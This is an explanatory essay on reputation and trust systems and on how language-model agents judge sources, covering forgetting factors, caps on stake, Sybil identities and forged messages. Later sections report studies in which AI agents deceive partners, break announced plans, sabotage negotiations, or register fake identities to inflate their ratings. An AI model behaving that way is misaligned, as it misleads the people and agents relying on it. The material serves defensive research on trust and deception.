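Sources can change, so Jøsang and Ismail let old evidence fade. Each time a report arrives, the system multiplies both counts by a forgetting factor, λ, before adding the new report. At λ = 1 old reports keep their full weight, and at λ = 0 only the latest report counts. Forgetting also limits how high a score can go. If each report adds 1 and λ = 0.9, the good count can't exceed 10, so even a perfect source stays below 0.92.

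Forgetting is fair to a source that has improved, but it also helps a hostile one recover. After its serious lie, the source in the example could go back to telling trivial truths. It would need 383 of them to bring its score back to 0.80 without forgetting, but only 39 at λ = 0.9, because every report, however trivial, shrinks the bad count by a tenth.

*On the Importance of Trust in Next-Generation Networked CPS Systems* (2021) uses two forgetting factors, so that good behaviour fades faster than bad. With factors of 0.9 for good reports and 0.99 for bad ones, the source would need about 400 trivial truths. The receiver could also let evidence fade with time instead of with each report, so that the source couldn't speed up the fading by sending more reports.

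Several simulations test sources that alternate between honesty and abuse. In *Achieving Trust-Based and Privacy-Preserving Customer Selection in Ubiquitous Computing* (2019), a source reached a score of 0.8165 after five good tasks and then sent false feedback. Its score dropped quickly but was back at 0.8045 after four more tasks. Recovery was slow in a version with both a forgetting factor and a "circuit-breaker" that the attack triggered, but the comparison doesn't show which of the two slowed it. *An Efficient Recommendation Filtering-based Trust Model for Securing Internet of Things* (2025) found that a scheme favouring recent behaviour gave an attacker a higher score just after a spell of good behaviour.

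A hostile source can also time its abuse to fit the receiver's memory. In *TrustGuard*, Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu (2005) simulated a peer-to-peer network in which some computers switched between good and bad behaviour every ten periods. They measured the burden on an attacker as the average amount by which its behaviour was better than its score. When the system remembered 5, 10 or 15 periods, the burdens were in the ratio 0.63 to 1 to 3.02. The burden was therefore about three times as large when the memory was longer than the attacker's cycle as when the two were the same length. They conclude that an attacker who knew the length of the memory would match its cycle to it.

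Their own score falls quickly after bad behaviour and rises slowly after good. To cover a longer history with little storage, they average older behaviour over increasingly long intervals, so eight stored numbers cover 256 periods. An attacker can still behave well until the score no longer covers its earlier bad behaviour, but this takes much longer.

Salehi-Abari and White (2010) proved that cheaters can always find a cycle of cheating and good behaviour that lets them exploit four well-known trust models indefinitely. They also proved that no fixed cycle works forever against a fifth model, AER. Under AER, the amount of good behaviour needed to regain a given level of trust increases with each cycle.

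These attacks are less effective when the receiver can turn to other sources. *ReDS* (2012) examines peer-to-peer networks in which a computer chooses among several others to look up information. An attacker must either pass up chances to attack while it rebuilds its score or keep a low score and rarely be chosen. When the computers learned quickly and strongly preferred high scores, the attacker managed only one attack, though one may be enough if the stake is high.

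### A cap on what a record can support

The receiver can limit the harm from a first lie by capping how much it will risk on the source's word alone. Suppose the cap equals the total stake of the source's confirmed true reports. After twenty such reports with a stake of 1 each, the cap is 20. If acting on the next claim would lose the receiver 100 should the claim be false, the risk exceeds the cap, even though the source's score is 0.95. The receiver must then confirm the claim independently or limit its response, so it can lose at most 20 to a lie.

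*AgentValve* (2026) argues for such limits in payments by AI agents. An agent that converts a reputation score directly into a decision to pay may risk any amount, because the score sets no limit. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) examines the incentives of the trusted agent. As its reputation improves, people entrust it with more business, which makes future trust more valuable but also increases what it can take in a single betrayal. When reputation isn't enough to prevent betrayal, financial penalties can change the agent's incentives.

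A hostile source can raise a cap based on the total of past stakes to 100 with eighty more trivial truths. If the cap is instead twice the largest stake on which the source has been right, the source must be right about matters of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and at least 50 to reach 100. As in Sobel's model, truth about large matters is better evidence than truth about small ones. Whichever formula the receiver uses, the cap must apply to the combined stake of all the claims the receiver is acting on at once. Otherwise, a source with a cap of 20 could send five false claims of 20 on the same night.

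For an alarm, the cap should apply to what the receiver would lose by responding to a false one, not to the size of the claimed disaster. Villagers who run to the pasture risk an hour's work whether the boy reports a threat to one sheep or to the whole flock. A modest record can therefore justify responding to a very serious warning, and a source can't get around the cap by exaggerating the danger. Reassurance needs a much better record, because if the lookout lies that there is no wolf and the villagers send the guards home, they could lose the flock.

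The cap does the most harm when a new source reports a real emergency. Suppose a hundred newcomers each report a fire, and a receiver loses 100 by responding to a report and 1,000 by ignoring a real fire. If 30 of the reports are true, a receiver that responds to all of them loses 10,000, while one whose cap for newcomers is zero ignores them all and loses 30,000. If only 5 are true, ignoring them all loses 5,000, half as much as responding to them all.

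A quick, reliable check that costs 5 would do better than either policy. With 30 real fires, the receiver would lose 500 on checks and 3,000 on responses, or 3,500 in all. The receiver should therefore check any claim above the cap when there is time. When there isn't, the receiver needs to give newcomers some initial allowance, which a hostile source can use again each time it returns under a new name.

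### Cheats in a simulated market

In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, Kerr and Cohen (2009) tested both problems in a simulated market with 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third followed a cheating strategy. Buyers discovered after 14 days whether a seller had cheated them. In the systems that shared information, buyers truthfully reported what they found to all the other buyers, which gave those systems the best possible conditions.

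The table covers three of the five systems and shows a cheat's profit as a percentage of an honest seller's, over the second half of 1,000 days. Anything above 100% means cheating was more profitable than honesty. In the second system, buyers relied only on their own experience. The third, Basic Trunits, caps sales by requiring a seller to hold enough trust units to cover the value of each one. The system sets those units aside until the buyer reports. The seller gains units if it was honest and loses the reserved units if it wasn't.

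| Cheating strategy | Beta system | Own experience only | Basic Trunits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat at random half the time | 63% | 122% | 0% |
| Be honest on small sales and cheat on large ones | 126% | 146% | 35% |
| Be honest for 45 days, cheat for 15, then open a new account | 59% | 139% | 101% |
| Cheat from the start, then open a new account | 229% | 5,573% | 292% |
| Use several strategies at once | 288% | 6,765% | 578% |

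The beta system worked against sellers who cheated at random but not against those who built trust on cheap sales, because Kerr and Cohen's version gave every sale the same weight. The cap in Basic Trunits stopped most of this, as expected. Basic Trunits did worse than the beta system against sellers who kept returning under new names, because every new account started with some free trust units.

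Cheats who behaved well for 45 days before each betrayal did poorly against the beta system because, after the first round, buyers had found sellers they trusted and preferred them to unknown ones. Cheats who never intended to deliver anything did much better. They advertised every product, including ones they couldn't supply, which made it harder for buyers to find an honest seller.

Even without new accounts, Basic Trunits has a flaw that Kerr and Cohen call surplus trust. A seller whose business stays the same size keeps earning units it doesn't need, and can cheat with them without losing any honest sales. A cap on a source's claims would have the same flaw if it kept rising above what the source's ordinary reports needed.

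Kerr and Cohen didn't try to optimize the details of each strategy, so a determined cheat might do better. They point out that simulated attacks can prove that a system is vulnerable but not that it is safe. Simulations like these also can't show how many real sellers would try such strategies.

### New names and invented friends

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) examine what a community can do when anyone can change names freely. In their model, players meet in random pairs. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can see each name's full history, but a player who changes names looks like a newcomer.

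If newcomers get full trust, a player can cheat, change names and start again. Friedman and Resnick propose that newcomers let established players cheat them some of the time. A player in good standing then has a reason to keep the same name. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does significantly better in a large population where players sometimes make mistakes.

Dues lower the average payoff from 1 to about 0.95 a round if players stay for ten rounds on average, and to about 0.86 if they stay for four. A new seller can pay these dues by accepting lower prices for a while, but a stranger reporting a fire has no time to earn trust first.

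Entry fees would allow people to trust newcomers, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may keep out honest people who are poor. Friedman and Resnick prefer a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary checks who each person is and certifies one pseudonym per person in each community. A blind signature, which is a cryptographic method, lets the intermediary certify the pseudonym without seeing it. Members can then distrust anyone who lacks a certified pseudonym, without learning the real identity of anyone who has one.

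A hostile source can also use many names at once, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an AI agent that registers many identities and has them vouch for one another to appear to have many satisfied customers. The report recommends tying every agent to a human principal, so others can see when several endorsements come from the same person and disregard them.

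This is already a problem in registries that use ERC-8004, a proposed standard for listing and rating AI agents on blockchains. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that on Ethereum, fake identities inflated scores most for agents that actually offered a service, the ones customers were most likely to choose. AgentValve reports that a single top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent above a typical trust threshold. Removing feedback from suspect reviewers left between 16% and 87% of rated agents with no feedback, depending on the blockchain.

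Ratings are harder to fake if they depend on payments. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used 66 million payments by AI agents, worth $6.1 million, to rate providers by their links to providers a buyer already trusted. They simulated attacks on the ratings of 813 buyers. Manipulating the ratings cost an attacker 20% of what those buyers spent, and was about 23 times as hard as manipulating a standard method that relies on similarities between buyers. But the payments averaged only about nine cents. Even a genuine record of them is weak evidence that a provider would be honest about a large sum, so the buyer would still need a cap.

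### Messages in an institution's name

An institution such as a bank often has a long record, but the record is relevant to a message only if the institution sent it. Jøsang and Ismail assume that the system has authenticated every participant and that nobody can change identity. An AI agent that receives messages from outside can't assume this.

Suppose an agent receives 10,000 messages in a bank's name, of which 100 are forged. The bank marks 1% of its own messages as urgent, while the forgers mark all of theirs, so the agent receives 99 genuine urgent messages and 100 forged ones. Although 99% of all the messages are genuine, an urgent one has only about a 50% chance of coming from the bank, however reliable the bank is. If the agent can discard 95 of the forgeries, the chance rises to 95%.

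The agent should therefore confirm who sent a message before it checks the sender's record. For an urgent request, it could contact the bank through an address or number it already had, rather than one given in the message.

The agent must also keep forgeries out of the bank's record. If all 99 genuine alarms were true, the bank's beta score for urgent messages would be 0.99. Adding the 100 forged alarms would lower it to 0.50. An enemy could therefore make the agent ignore the bank's real warnings, even if the agent had never acted on a forgery.

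Authentication shows which account or device sent a message, but not who controls it. Moscow had good reason to trust its network's radio sets until the Germans captured them. A request that is unusual for the institution therefore needs separate confirmation, even when it comes through the right channel.

### Several people behind one account

With repeat users, the agent may be able to identify the account that sent a message but not the person. Suppose a parent and a teenager share an account, and the parent has sent ten true reports while the teenager has sent ten invented ones as jokes. Separate beta scores would be 0.92 for the parent and 0.08 for the teenager, but the account's score is 0.50.

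If the parent and the teenager are equally likely to send the next report, 0.50 is a reasonable estimate of the chance that it is true, but it is too low when the parent is writing and too high when the teenager is. The agent can improve the estimate by using the fact that one person probably sends all the reports in a session. If the first report in a session is true, the parent probably sent it, and the next has about an 85% chance of being true. Simply adding the first report to the account's record would raise the score only to 0.52.

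Separate profiles would solve the problem if people used them honestly. The agent could also ask another member of the household to confirm a report before doing anything that would be harmful if the report were false. It should not treat a joke from a shared account as proof that everyone who uses the account is a liar.

Every user is a newcomer to an agent that remembers nothing from earlier conversations. Users can't earn or lose trust across conversations, so the agent has to rely on a fixed cap on trust and on whatever it can check during the current one.

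### What the ledger should hold

A score leaves out much of what the receiver needs, so the receiver should keep a ledger of individual reports and calculate scores from it. The example below is a ledger for a night watchman who reports to an agent that dispatches guards to a warehouse. The stake is what the agent's employer would lose if the agent relied on the watchman's report or silence and he was wrong.

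| Claim | Stake | Outcome | How the outcome was verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loading door is jammed, so send a mechanic | 1 | True | Mechanic's report |
| There are intruders at the fence, so send guards | 10 | Guards found nobody | Unverified, since their arrival may have scared intruders away |
| No report | 50 | Thieves robbed the main store | Camera footage of the thieves passing his post |
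| All is quiet, so the extra guards can leave | 50 | True | Stock count the next morning |

A score based only on the watchman's alarms would be 0.50 if the agent counted the second alarm as false and 0.67 if it left that alarm out. Neither score would reflect the theft he failed to report. The ledger therefore needs a line for missed emergencies, which the agent can fill in from cameras or insurance claims.

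The agent should write down the claim and its stake before it learns the outcome. Otherwise, someone may later remember "there could be intruders" as "there are intruders", or decide that a false report was about something unimportant. If the source gave a probability, the agent should record that in the ledger too, so that one uneventful night doesn't count as proof that a 5% warning was wrong.

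The verification column records "nobody found out" separately from "true" and "false". The beta system can handle uncertain outcomes because r and s can be fractions, and setting both to zero leaves the score unchanged. The agent might give an unverified alarm a small negative weight, since an honest alarm is somewhat more likely to be followed by a sighting. It should also remember that undetected lies can inflate a score, as they did for Arcaklioglu and Eksin's phone seller.

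Whoever reports the outcomes may also lie. Jurca and Faltings (2007), in *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, propose a method for services that a client buys repeatedly. The provider can first admit a failure and refund the client. If it claims that the service was good, the client gives feedback. When the two disagree, one of them must be lying, so the provider suffers from the bad report and the client pays a small fine.

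In one equilibrium of this system, providers do their best and admit their failures, because an unhappy client would leave. But the fine can also discourage honest complaints, especially from clients with no good alternative. Jurca and Faltings show that a client can overcome this by complaining every time despite the fines, until the provider learns that cheating won't go unreported. The equivalent for the watchman's ledger would be to let him correct a report before the agent checks it, and to record mistakes he admits separately from those others discover.

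## Tests of language-model agents as judges of sources

To use a ledger like the watchman's well, an agent has to estimate how reliable a source is, choose an action that suits the estimate, and notice when a reliable source has gained a reason to lie. Researchers have tested the first two abilities in language models fairly directly, but there is much less evidence about whether models notice a new motive to lie.

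### Picking out the reliable source

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, gave models multiple-choice questions along with answers from four peer agents. The models could also see the same peers' answers to five earlier questions. One peer was always right, and the other three made small errors that led to wrong answers. The history didn't show which answers were right, so a model had to judge them before it could judge the peers.

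On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, four of the five models identified the reliable peer more than 90% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On GPQA, a set of harder science questions, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 85%, but two small Qwen models scored only 40–53%, even after training for the task. The small models probably couldn't identify which of the old answers were right, and a receiver that can't check a source's past claims can learn little from its record.

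A model may also ignore a record that it can read. In an earlier experiment with two peers, Zhou and colleagues trained small models that saw the peers' history and current answers together. They then had the peer with the perfect record give a wrong answer and the other peer give a right one. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse, but the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% on mathematics problems and rose slightly on coding problems. When both peers were wrong, its accuracy dropped to 49% on mathematics and 32% on coding. It had apparently followed whichever current answer looked more convincing and given little weight to the peers' records.

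Zhou and colleagues address the problem by splitting the task into two steps. The model first sees only the history and writes a summary of each peer's reliability. It then sees the summary, the new question and the new answers, but not the history. When peers gave answers without reasons, this method raised Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy on the coding problems from 50% to 76%, with no training.

An agent that receives alarms could likewise look up the source's record before reading each one, so that a vivid message doesn't lead it to neglect the record. But it would then judge the source without knowing what the new claim is about or how much is at stake. In Sobel's model, whether a clean record deserves trust depends on both, so the agent would need to review the full record again after reading the claim.

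### When the trusted peer turns wrong

Zhou and colleagues also reversed the peers for stronger models that used the summaries. The table shows accuracy on MMLU-Pro when peers gave answers without reasons.

| Model | No peers | Peers, but no history | Peers and a summary of their record | The same, when the trusted peer turns wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 84.4% | 96.7% | 46.7% |
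| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 83.3% | 92.2% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 81.1% |

Compared with answering alone, Gemini 3 Flash gained 11 points by trusting the reliable peer and lost 39 when that peer turned wrong. On these figures, it would do better to ignore its peers if the trusted one turned wrong more than about 22% of the time. GPT-5-mini gained less from the record but lost almost nothing in the reversed test. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it balanced the record against its own judgement of the answer.

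Gemini 3 Flash read the peer's record correctly. Nothing in it warned of the change, so any model that trusted the peer was bound to lose something. Its mistake was to neglect other evidence, since it could have answered most of these questions itself. The air traffic controllers with their own screens were in a similar position, and they used what they could see. Zhou and colleagues warn that explicit trust may lead agents to rely too much on a peer that later fails or is compromised.

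### How much to check

In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured trust by how much an agent paid to check its partners. Four agents had to assemble a four-part password, and each knew only its own part. An agent could spend one of its four coins to check another part. Submitting a wrong password eliminated the agent that submitted it, but if no agent submitted a password in a round, the game eliminated one at random. Agents that escaped kept their remaining coins.

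The model under test played three of the agents, and the fourth, D, followed a script. As a baseline, Chen used the same model with no memory of earlier games. The table gives the average number of checks per game, counting only games in which D was right.

| Model | No memory | D always right | D wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
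| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The four larger models checked a reliable team far less than a team of strangers, but they differed widely in how they reacted to one early failure by D. Over the next ten games, all of which D got right, Gemini 3.1 Pro checked about as much as if it had no history with D, while Sonnet checked no more than if D had never failed.

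In another version, D was right for three games, wrong for two and right for the remaining six. In the games where D was right, Opus averaged 2.5 checks and Sonnet 2.9. Chen compared this with a version in which D's two failures came in the first two games. A good start made Opus more forgiving of the failures and GPT-5.1 less forgiving. In the last three games, Opus aimed 39% of its checks at D if the failures had come after a good start and 55% if they had come first, while GPT-5.1 aimed 92% and 82%.

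The order of D's failures should matter only if D may have changed, and in that case later failures should count for more. This makes Opus's leniency hard to defend. But Chen ran each version that included failures just ten times per model, so these comparisons are rough.

Two failures in a row also caused more suspicion than two failures four games apart. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D when the failures were adjacent and 24% when they were spread out, even though the spread-out failures included a more recent one. Chen suggests that the models remember a partner as a short story, and that adjacent failures make a clearer one. The agents may also have missed some of the scattered failures. Nobody told them when D was wrong, so they had to infer it from conflicting answers or a failed password, and an agent that has begun to trust a partner checks less.

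GPT-5.1 was the quickest to trust and earned the most in every version. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly trusted and earned the least, and 99% of its deaths in the versions with failures came from rounds in which nobody submitted a password. This game favours trust, because hesitation is deadly and D is wrong in at most three games out of eleven. The models might have ranked differently in a game where one well-timed lie killed the whole team.

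### Choosing an action

Fewer checks are a sign of trust, but they don't show whether an agent checked the right amount. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) presents 324 scenarios in which the best action can be calculated exactly. Each scenario has three decisions, such as whether to rely on a partner, test it, help it or do the work without it. Nine concern responses to alarms.

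In one scenario, an agent has to complete a small job of type X, a job of type Y and a large job of type X. Its partner has a 70% chance of being good at X. A good partner succeeds 90% of the time and a weak one 30%. The agent can delegate each job for free and see the result, or pay for a backup that guarantees the job but reveals nothing about the partner. After the first job, a software change creates a 40% chance that the partner's ability at X is redrawn, with good and weak equally likely.

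If the partner succeeds at the first job, the chance that it is good at X rises to 87.5%, and the software change then lowers it to 72.5%. The partner would then fail the last job 26.5% of the time. A failure loses 12, so delegating loses 3.18 on average. The backup costs 3.50, so the agent should delegate. If the partner fails the first job, delegating the last one would lose 5.88 on average, so the agent should buy the backup. The result of the Y job changes neither choice. The same calculation would apply to a source that an enemy may have captured.

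| Model | Best action in all three decisions | Bought a test when skipping it was better (of 32) | Paid a little more at first to learn about a partner when this was best (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 0 |
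| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 3 |

Most of the models were better at judging whether a difference in evidence should change their choice than at choosing the best option. Chu and Huang wrote 36 pairs of histories and tested whether each model changed its choice between the two histories when it should and kept it otherwise. Gemini, Sonnet and DeepSeek did so in all 36 pairs, but chose the best available option for both histories in 35, 31 and 34 pairs, respectively.

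In one pair of histories, for example, the best choice was to keep the ordinary contract after a partner passed a quality check and to pay for a contract that rewarded performance after a failed check. Gemini and Sonnet paid for the performance contract after a pass and for a still more expensive guaranteed contract after a failure. They were right to buy more protection after a failure than after a pass, but they bought too much in both cases.

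The seven models made a similar mistake when they bought 108 unnecessary tests, 61 of which could not have lowered later losses even if they had been free. A test is worthless if the agent would do the same thing whatever the result. For the same reason, an agent gains nothing by investigating a source's honesty if it will respond to the alarm either way, unless it expects to use the answer later.

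Some models also overlooked the chance to learn from ordinary work. In one scenario, two advisers each propose a route. Reserving both routes is slightly better for the first job, with an expected loss of 1.837 compared with 1.860 for relying on one particular adviser. But an agent that reserves both learns only whether at least one route worked, so it learns little about either adviser. Relying on the one adviser tests that adviser and reduces the total expected loss over three jobs from 9.28 to 8.68. Sonnet and Haiku reserved both. Sonnet was generally willing to pay for information, though. In seven matched pairs of scenarios, it always bought a useful audit but never chose the job assignment that would have been equally informative.

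Chu and Huang also tested the models' decisions separately from their estimates by giving them the exact probabilities of their partners' hidden states in 24 scenarios. Luna then corrected four of its six earlier errors but made three new ones, and Haiku corrected six but made five new ones. A receiver that calculates μ perfectly may therefore still choose badly.

At least one current model, GPT-5.6 Sol, can do nearly all of these calculations. But the instructions stated every probability and loss, whereas someone who receives real alarms has to estimate them. Each model also went through each scenario only once, and three decisions are too few for a partner to build a long reputation.

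### Identifying a saboteur and failing to use it

Sarker and colleagues adapted the beta system using repeated negotiations in which agents had to estimate reliability from behaviour, without being given probabilities. Five parties negotiated 20 projects in a row, and each deal needed four votes. One party secretly wanted every negotiation to fail but had to give plausible reasons for its votes. After each negotiation, the honest agents gave every other party a trust score. To do this, they counted good and bad behaviour for the beta formula, applied a fixed list of measures, or used their own criteria.

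Sarker and colleagues focused on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. In the main setting, two honest parties bargained hard and two compromised more readily. By the fifth negotiation, the agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82% of assessments, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. No scoring method was best for both models, but detection stayed above 89% for both with the beta system.

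Every negotiation included a deal that all four honest parties could accept and pass without the saboteur's vote. The table shows how often Grok's agents reached a deal, with ranges covering the three scoring methods.

| Information given to honest agents | Two hard bargainers | One hard bargainer |
|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 41.5% | 45.5% |
| Trust scores, no guidance | 41.0–46.5% | 35.5–45.0% |
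| Guidance, with every score fixed at 0.5 | 36.5% | 49.0% |
| Guidance, with random scores | 46.5% | 55.5% |
| Guidance, with real trust scores | 50.5–53.5% | 58.0–68.5% |

The scores did not significantly improve either model's results without guidance on what they meant and how to use them when proposing and voting. The benefit of the guidance depended on the scores being informative, since fixed and random scores brought no significant gain over having no scores.

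Better scores don't explain the gain from guidance. With one hard bargainer, Sarker and colleagues gave guided Grok agents the scores that unguided agents had produced, and the guided agents' deal rate was still 16 to 31 percentage points higher. Gemini benefited less from guidance, even though some of its scores were more accurate.

The agents' written reasoning suggests why knowing who the saboteur was wasn't enough. Some agents correctly predicted that the saboteur would reject a proposal, concluded that the deal was lost, and rejected it too. Their predictions helped the saboteur block the deal, which needed only four votes and would have passed if every honest party had accepted.

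A score can also lead an agent to distrust the wrong party. With the fixed list of measures, only 27–30% of Gemini's votes on proposals from parties it distrusted were on the saboteur's proposals, and most of the rest were on proposals from honest hard bargainers. A party that often refuses because it wants better terms has a record much like that of a party that wants no deal, just as a lookout's mistakes can resemble lies.

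### A reliable source with a reason to lie

None of the tests described here exposes a model to a source that tells the truth to earn trust and then lies when the stake is large enough, as Sobel's enemy does. The saboteur was hostile from the start and obstructed often, so its average behaviour revealed its hostility. Chen's partner began well, but its failures were scripted errors from which it gained nothing. Zhou and colleagues' reversed peers had no motive either.

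Some tests examine a source's motives without a long record. Chu and Huang report that Addison Wu and colleagues (2025) found that language models can allow for a speaker's motives in controlled tasks but do so less consistently with realistic advertising. The models became more sensitive to motives when something drew attention to those motives. An agent could therefore be instructed to ask, before acting on a large claim, what the source would gain if the claim were false but believed.

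A receiver's trust also affects how well a lie works. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), the experimenters set a customer agent's initial trust, and another agent had a reason to deceive it. Among the 11 models that lied often enough to compare, about 18% of lies succeeded when the customer's trust was low and 58% when it was high. When the experimenters told the agents to lie, the figures were 5% and 43%. Some of these percentages are based on few lies, so they are only rough.

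The agents lied about equally often to trusting and suspicious customers. The enemy in Sobel's model would have taken the customer's trust into account, so these agents either couldn't see that trust or didn't use it in their planning. The customers had also done nothing to learn whom to trust, so the experiment shows that misplaced trust is dangerous but not how a liar might earn trust.

Frequent liars are easier to recognize. In *LH-Deception* (2025), a supervising agent updated its trust in a working agent after each task, on a scale from −1 to 1. DeepSeek V3-0324 deceived the supervisor at a rate of about 80% and ended with a score below −0.75. In general, models that deceived more had lower scores. These results are weak evidence of how well an agent would judge a source that lies once in twenty reports.

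A source's honesty in one situation may not carry over to another. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had three leading models play six games in which each agent made a private plan, announced what it would do and then acted. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all of its announcements in another. Where deception was most common, more than 90% of the broken announcements already contradicted the agent's private plan when it made them. A receiver that had watched such a model only in the game where it was honest would predict its behavior in the other game poorly.

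Shi and colleagues also found that some models treated announcements as commitments while others treated them as cheap talk. As a result, some models earned higher payoffs than others from the first round, and the gaps remained after ten. Ten rounds were apparently not enough for the losing models to adjust fully to partners whose announcements weren't commitments.

Ettinger and Jehiel's Paris game could serve as the missing test. A model would play the receiver, see four true reports, and then receive a fifth that counts five times as much as the others. In a control version, the fifth report would count the same as the rest. The source's record would be identical in both versions, so a model that became more cautious only when the stake rose would be responding to the source's motive. A model that gave the same answer in both would be making the same mistake as many of the human players.

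### What an agent carries between conversations

A language model works from the text it receives, so an earlier conversation can affect how an assistant judges a user only if the surrounding software has saved something from it and supplies that again. Otherwise, every user is new to the assistant, which is then in the same position as Chen's memoryless agents.

Chen's agents kept a running summary of past games, while Sarker and colleagues' agents carried only their trust scores from one negotiation to the next. Those scores were enough to identify a party that constantly obstructed deals. Neither experiment shows whether such memory would be enough against a source that behaves well until the stakes are high.

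A summary, like a score, may leave out what the past claims were about. For example, a user who has only reported late deliveries might say that the company's payments must go to a new account within the hour. A saved note that this user has always been reliable would make the assistant more likely to comply, although nothing in the user's record is comparable to this request.
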